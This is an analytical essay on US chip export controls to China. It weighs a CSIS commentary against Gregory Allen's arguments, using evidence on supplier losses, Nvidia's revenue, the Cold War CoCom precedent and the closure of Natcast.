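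Macchiavelli, a co-author of the study, argues against export controls in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS, but concedes that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how much they speed up Chinese innovation. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes some evidence from an earlier period, a study in which controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Allen's account could fit this result, because the controls of those years alarmed Chinese companies without doing much to cut them off from foreign help.

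The export controls have probably sped up purchases of Chinese machines, especially those that are easier to make, but it is much less clear whether they have also sped up the invention of the harder ones.

### What American suppliers lost

Crosignani and colleagues' study is again the most careful source on the second claim. They collected by hand every addition of a Chinese organisation to three US restriction lists, including the Entity List, and used a commercial database to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists.

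In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's share price fell 2.5 per cent relative to the level predicted from the wider market's movements. This reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, and that of all 156 suppliers by about $130 billion. Over the next three years, compared with similar companies, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 per cent lower and their workforce 6.6 per cent smaller. Banks gave them smaller term loans, for shorter periods and at higher interest rates.

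The damage went beyond the sales the government had stopped. American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list and took on fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared a customer would resell their goods to a listed company. They did not replace these customers with others in the United States or allied countries. The revenue of non-American companies that sold to the listed Chinese firms rose.

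The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' guesses about future profits, not a loss of sales. It comes from 250 events between 2010 and 2022 and covers suppliers in several industries, so it is not the cost of the October 2022 chip controls, although CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a paper by three of Allen's colleagues, presents it that way. For October 2022 itself, *Collateral Damage* gives a more direct measure, an index of the 30 largest US chip companies, which fell 8 per cent after the announcement and later recovered.

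The 8.6 per cent may also be slightly too high. Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. With those cases included, the results are in the same direction but less precise.

Allen's figures for toolmakers look like a flat contradiction. He found that the three largest American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue in China faster than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024. The same was true of ASML and of Japan's two leading suppliers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. Yet all of these results can be right:

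- **Different companies.** Allen's three giants could still sell China machines for making older chips, which Chinese factories wanted in huge numbers. Many of the 156 suppliers had no such market to fall back on.
- **Different periods.** Allen's series continues through the stockpiling of 2023 and 2024, while the supplier accounts end in 2022. Executives at ASML and Lam Research acknowledged in 2024 that Chinese customers had been buying ahead of need, so some of the growth was borrowed from later years.
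- **Different measures.** Allen reports growth, and Crosignani and colleagues report a shortfall against similar companies. If those companies grew by 20 per cent, a supplier with 8.6 per cent less revenue than it would otherwise have had still grew by almost 10 per cent.

The toolmakers kept their revenue partly by moving production abroad. Allen divided the three companies' equipment sales in China by all US exports of chipmaking machinery to China. In 2016 the ratio was 1.1, so nearly everything the companies sold there could have come from American factories. The ratio rose to 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024, when American factories could have supplied at most a third of the companies' sales in China.

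The early controls encouraged US toolmakers to move production abroad, because they mostly applied to goods leaving US soil. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that, as he understood a new rule, it would affect the tools the company made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Chinese customers later began to demand shipment from outside the United States. Because the commentary is concerned with the strength of American industry, this shift may matter more to its argument than lost sales, and a company's total revenue does not show it.

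### Forecasts of lost research money

In the worst case, lower sales would shrink research budgets and smaller budgets would further reduce sales, a cycle that *Collateral Damage* calls a "death spiral".

Estimates of the money at stake come mostly from models of a complete break with China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an ITIF report, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year. An older factsheet from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the loss at $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs. Boston Consulting Group, quoted in CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*, expected American companies to lose 37 per cent of their revenue under a total ban and 16 per cent if Washington kept the restrictions then in place.

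No administration has imposed a complete ban, so these totals are a poor measure of what the controls have cost. In Long's breakdown of the $77 billion, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion, and companies in mainland China only $9 billion. In the first year, at least, most of the money would go to America's allies and little to the Chinese rivals the commentary warns about.

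CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research budgets, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers cut jobs but not capital spending. Companies might still have spent more with full access to China, but neither study found signs of a self-reinforcing decline.

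### Nvidia after the H20

A harder test of the revenue claim came in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion financial hit. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* cites that hit as proof that the controls were weakening American competitiveness.

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Licensed data-centre chips for China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2 per cent of the total. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) later quoted the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had not included any in its forecast. Nvidia still forecast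 revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter.

The remaining obstacle is largely on the Chinese side. Washington had approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports and is still keeping most of the chips out, even though China is short of computing power. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so those chips have about two-thirds of the total processing power that Epoch AI estimates for everything Huawei will make this year.

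### Other buyers now, lost customers later

Nvidia was able to double its revenue despite losing the Chinese market because other customers were waiting to buy its chips. Allen argues that the same applies to chipmaking equipment, because demand for machines depends on worldwide demand for chips. If China cannot buy an advanced machine, a chipmaker in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy it and make the chips instead. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from worldwide demand for wafers and that it "doesn't matter" which country produces them.

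The argument is even stronger for AI chips as long as they are scarce, since any chip withheld from China goes to the next buyer in the queue. It is weaker for a product designed for one market, like the H20. It may fail altogether for ordinary components, which is probably why the suppliers in Crosignani and colleagues' study did not find new customers.

The reply is that market share matters even when revenue is not falling. Shivakumar and his colleagues warned in their 2024 CSIS report that losing share in China could undermine American companies over time. When the current shortage ends, Nvidia may want Chinese customers who have by then built their data centres around Huawei's chips.

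Allen answers that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards, and the extra revenue would do little for the American lead. The analogy is persuasive for the Chinese state but less so for companies such as Alibaba, which buy chips to run a business and might have stayed with Nvidia if both governments had let them. The chips in Hong Kong are consistent with both Allen's view that no change in US policy would now win the market back and the commentary's claim that the controls helped to lose it.

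The loss will probably affect toolmakers sooner than Nvidia, because they depend more on China. China accounted for 37 per cent of world equipment spending in 2025, according to SEMI. Tom's Hardware reported that Tokyo Electron's finance chief expected China's share to drop to about 35 per cent in one financial year and perhaps below 30 per cent in the next. Some of that drop may reflect growth elsewhere, since Taiwan's spending rose 90 per cent in 2025. But Yole expects Chinese suppliers to hold 39 per cent of their home market by 2030. At 2025 spending levels, that would cost foreign toolmakers nearly $8 billion a year in sales.

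## Historical comparisons, policy advice and reception: the contrast with Gregory Allen

Sales and supplier figures can't show how China would have behaved without export controls, so both Gregory Allen and the commentary by Shivakumar and his colleagues also argue from history. The commentary compares the chip controls with those of the Cold War, while Allen compares chips with industries where Washington did not impose export controls.

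### The Cold War and CoCom

The CSIS commentary cautions policymakers against drawing encouragement from what it calls the "largely successful" effort to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union. It argues that the goods controlled then were mostly large, separate items that changed slowly, such as aircraft engines. The United States sold the Soviet Union little except grain, which made controls easier to enforce. China, once poor even at copying American information technology, has also become a major innovator. This last point compares China with its own past. The commentary doesn't discuss how innovative the Soviet Union was, which may be the most important part of the comparison.

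The passage also wrongly states that the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations (ordinary tariffs without a yearly review) in 1992. Congress passed the law granting this status in 2000, and it took effect in 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization. The error does not affect the argument, because American and Chinese supply chains are just as entangled either way.

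The Western regime was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom, 1949–1994), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, gives a much less confident assessment of CoCom's effectiveness than the commentary does. It cites a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but the estimate was made by someone who had run the Pentagon's export control programme. The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. A 2023 Hoover Institution review, cited in *Mutually Assured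 Deregulation* (2025), found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology.

CoCom's lists included computers and software, so the controlled goods were more like today's than the commentary suggests. Large goods also reached the Soviet Union despite the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology, and the Soviet Union had illegally obtained hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and making microelectronics. A CIA official remarked that such equipment "doesn't go out of this country in a diplomatic pouch". In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, and a Leningrad shipyard then built quieter submarine propellers. This case weakens the commentary's view that the weight of chipmaking equipment makes it easier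 to control, because although weight hinders smugglers, it doesn't stop a manufacturer that is willing to sell.

The commentary is more convincing about trade. Lind and Mastanduno put the Warsaw Pact's share of CoCom members' trade at no more than 10 per cent, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those countries have much more to lose from controls than CoCom's members did, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals.

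Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and installing anything new put the quota at risk. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology. Chinese companies are far better at absorbing foreign technology, so Lind and Mastanduno expect the present controls to achieve less than CoCom did.

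The Cold War therefore supports the commentary's pessimism better than it acknowledges. The commentary rejects the comparison on the grounds that CoCom largely worked, while Lind and Mastanduno accept the comparison and reach much the same conclusion. But Lind and Mastanduno's evidence on China is weaker than their evidence on the Soviet Union. For example, they credit SMIC with 5 nm chips, but teardowns of its newest process place it well short of that. A lead of two to five years, which looks modest in a contest that lasted four decades, might also matter a great deal in AI.

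CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* offers more recent precedents. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until 1999, and foreign companies began to displace American software makers. In the early 2000s it tried to keep China "two generations behind" in processors, which encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Lind and Mastanduno add satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign companies designed American parts out of their products. But buyers of encryption and satellites could find other suppliers, so these cases are a poor guide to EUV lithography, which has only one supplier.

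### Solar cells, electric cars and submarines

Allen's comparisons first appeared in his November 2024 study for CSIS. He repeated them, in many places word for word, in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Allen 2025). One comparison is with solar power, where the United States did not restrict equipment exports and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines that make them. Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, is also a leader in solar equipment.

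Tesla, an American company, helped to train its own competitors in electric cars. It began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. By November 2024, according to a Chinese state newspaper, more than 95 per cent of the parts for its Shanghai factory came from within China. The same supply chain now serves Tesla's rivals, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for them.

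These cases show that China can build a dominant industry without an American ban to provoke it, and that foreign companies can speed up the process by taking part. They don't show that a ban has no effect. Allen doesn't claim that controls would have prevented China's rise in either industry, and he warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes.

The solar comparison also poses a problem for Allen, who attributes China's different results in the two industries mainly to the greater complexity of chipmaking machines. If he is right, that complexity also explains much of China's slow progress in advanced chipmaking equipment, and the controls explain less of it.

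Allen uses his submarine thought experiment against both the lost-revenue and self-sufficiency arguments. Either argument alone would favour selling China nuclear submarines, which nobody wants to do. Allen is right that these arguments cannot settle the matter by themselves, because the buyer also gets to use and copy the product. This point applies well to chipmaking equipment, which Chinese companies have a record of reverse engineering.

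The submarine comparison applies less well to AI chips, because the only customers for submarines are navies, which will pay for a domestic version almost regardless of price. Allen himself explained in his October 2022 CSIS report, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, that most AI developers in China relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that anyone who left it would have to solve many hard software problems again. He cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of China's AI chip sales. Selling more chips would have reinforced that dependence, whereas selling a submarine creates no similar dependence.

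### Allen's position from 2022 to 2025

The 2022 report began with an objection much like the commentary's. After news emerged that September that Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China, critics called the policy self-defeating, arguing that it would give Chinese chip designers the revenue to catch up.

Allen called this reasoning sound but thought it applied only if the ban covered nothing but chips. The rules of 7 October also cut off design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components China would need to build such equipment itself. A Chinese designer might gain Nvidia's former customers, but it would have no factory able to make a competitive chip. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill" and wrote that the United States was "done with half measures".

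By late 2023 Allen had changed his mind. He told The Wire China that there were two consistent policies. The United States could sell China almost everything and let American companies invest the profits, or it could sell almost nothing and deny China the tools to replace American suppliers. The worst choice was to keep announcing that it intended to hold China back while still selling it those tools. He thought the October 2022 controls had done this in practice, as had much of the first Trump administration's policy. Officials had also expected that SMIC would have to shut or sharply reduce its advanced production without American spare parts and maintenance, but it did not.

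Allen stated the criticism more sharply in the November 2024 CSIS study. He wrote that half measures incur "nearly all of the costs" of an aggressive policy and bring comparatively few of the benefits. When the next round of controls came out that December, he told ChinaTalk that they were stronger than the last but still a mixed picture. In April 2025, days before the commentary appeared, he told a House subcommittee that such compromises come about when agencies argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or none at all, then settle on "attack without the surprise" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

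This line of argument is risky because a supporter of controls can blame almost any failure on a lack of strictness. Allen largely avoids this problem by naming specific mistakes, such as the chip thresholds that Nvidia easily met and the months of warning before the memory controls. But the commentary's authors could reply that governments will keep making such mistakes, and that a policy should be judged with those mistakes included.

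In his Senate testimony of December 2025, Allen still called the implementation flawed but left out the passage on half measures. He put more emphasis on what the controls had prevented. He considered it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be built in China if there were no limits on chips. He also suggested that Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's best if they had not been blocked from buying EUV machines, one of which SMIC had reportedly ordered in April 2018. Neither claim can be checked directly. He said that the controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies, a much milder description than "intent to kill".

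Allen has consistently answered the objection that export controls are self-defeating by pointing to equipment controls, which he told the senators were the most important controls. SMIC's long stay at 7 nm supports his view, but the rapid growth of China's own toolmakers does not, because the October 2022 limits on components were supposed to hold them back.

### Where the two sides agree and differ

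Allen and the CSIS commentary agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both expect controls to slow China without stopping it, regard equipment as a firmer point of control than chips, and describe enforcement as leaky. The commentary also takes its account of the controls' aims from Allen, but lists three aims instead of his four because it combines design software and equipment. They disagree mainly about why the controls have disappointed and what to do next.

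| | The commentary | Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of controls | Keep the most advanced technology from China, as one part of a wider policy | Keep China short of advanced chips and make self-sufficiency slow and expensive |
| Cause of China's drive | Existing ambitions, which the controls greatly intensified | Long-standing ambitions, which no change in US policy would now reverse |
| Weight of lost revenue | Heavy, because it pays for research | Light, because demand for advanced equipment moves to other countries |
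| Main failure | Relying on controls without enough investment at home | Half measures, loopholes and too much warning |
| Remedy | Public support for research, engineers and chip companies | Tighter controls, applied faster and together with allies |

CSIS does not take policy positions, as Allen told the Senate, so neither text gives an institutional view. Others at CSIS hold views closer to the commentary's than to Allen's. Reinsch and Junusova (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that export controls on design software and services push China to develop its own and so undermine American leadership. Reinsch had reviewed drafts of Allen's November 2024 study.

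Allen's remedy depends heavily on other governments, and the history of CoCom is discouraging. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict chip technology only under "significant duress". The United States has more leverage now because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, but using that leverage gives foreign companies a reason to replace American technology.

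### Public research and the end of Natcast

The CSIS commentary recommends that governments spend much more on chip research and training engineers than they do under recent laws such as the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but it gives no figure. Its one American example is the National Center for the Advancement of Semiconductor Technology, or Natcast, a non-profit organisation created in 2023 to run a research consortium of government and industry. The authors called Natcast "a positive step" and said that its work and related programmes would need "substantial and sustained public support".

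Natcast lost its support less than five months later. Its main agreement with the government, worth up to $7.4 billion, dated from 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. According to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser*, this was virtually all of Natcast's funding and was supposed to last until 2034. On 25 August, Commerce Secretary Lutnick (2025) told Natcast in *Natcast CEO Letter* that the previous administration had created it illegally. He argued that an agency needs authority from Congress to set up a corporation, and that the CHIPS Act had ordered a research centre without authorising a company to run it.

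The US Department of Commerce declared the agreement invalid and took the centre away from Natcast. Natcast (2025) told members in a letter on 4 September that it was still assessing its next steps with the department. Zhang (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* that by late November Natcast had closed and the department was taking a "venture-capital approach" to the research money.

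Federal support for chip research continues in another form. In October 2026 the government announced awards of up to $389 million to four companies for work on power semiconductors, which control the flow of electricity, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Semiconductor Today's *Vertical Semiconductor gains $73m in US CHIPS Act funding* describes a letter of intent with a start-up from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is developing power transistors for AI data centres. The Commerce Department oversees $50 billion in semiconductor programmes in total, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2026).

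Grants to individual companies may well produce useful technology, but they don't replace a consortium whose members share research. Natcast closed too early to show whether its model would have worked. The programme was planned to last until 2034, yet it proved easier to end than many of the export controls. Its closure shows that the commentary compares the two policies unevenly, since it assesses export controls on their actual results, including smuggling and loopholes, but public research on its expected benefits.

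Export controls and chip subsidies don't compete for much money either. BIS, which runs the controls, has a tiny budget compared with the CHIPS Act. Congress passed that act two months before the October 2022 controls, so Washington was already trying to do both.

Public money is also small next to private spending. Allen told the Senate that five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026, compared with about $326 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo programme. But most of the AI money goes into computing infrastructure, and only some of it funds the chip industry's research, through sales of the industry's products. The case for public funding is strongest for work that companies have little reason to pay for alone, such as training engineers and early research on new materials.

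### Reception

The commentary has drawn few direct responses. There appears to be no published rebuttal and no discussion of it in Congress or in academic journals. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites Shivakumar and colleagues on its page about US controls on AI chips. CSIS published an audio version of the commentary, read by a synthetic voice.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, used the same smuggling cases as the commentary, including "Luxuriate Your Life" and the dies from TSMC, without naming it. The article attributed the TSMC figure to congressional testimony and cited a CSIS analysis for remarks by Huawei's founder that don't appear in the commentary. Allen had published most of the arguments in his Senate testimony five months before the commentary appeared, so the testimony isn't a reply to it, although it reads like one.

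The commentary's argument is much more widely discussed than the commentary itself. In May 2025, ITIF made a harsher version of the argument, calling the Biden administration's controls on AI chips largely a failure from the start and the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease", though it accepted that Washington should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military. In December, ITIF also criticised the Trump administration for lacking a clear and consistent policy. An article from CEPA, another Washington think tank, likewise concluded that controls offer at best a temporary head start.

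The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) defends the controls against the charge that they failed to stop Chinese AI. It says their purpose was to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese AI's progress. This doesn't contradict the commentary, which accepts that the controls caused a delay but describes the delay as brief. FDD also says that DeepSeek's main models relied on chips from before the controls or on rented computers abroad. That leaves out DeepSeek's H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally under the 2022 rules.

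Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more positive at a House hearing on 7 May 2025. She called the controls "a huge success", though imperfectly applied and enforced, then qualified this to "the signs of being a huge success", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* offers a better answer to the commentary's claim about Chinese motives. China already knows that Washington could cut off its chips, so it will support its own industry even if the United States relaxes the rules. Further controls therefore add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they still impede its AI. On this view, even if the early controls strengthened that drive, as the commentary claims, there is little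 reason to loosen them now.

Two supporters of controls quoted by The Cipher Brief hold views close to the commentary's. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to develop a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, and considers equipment controls the best way to delay it. He also thinks technology to verify a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. In April 2026 Congress was considering a bill to require such checks, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, says that controls gain time and "the question is what we do with that time". Shivakumar and his colleagues would want to use it for research.
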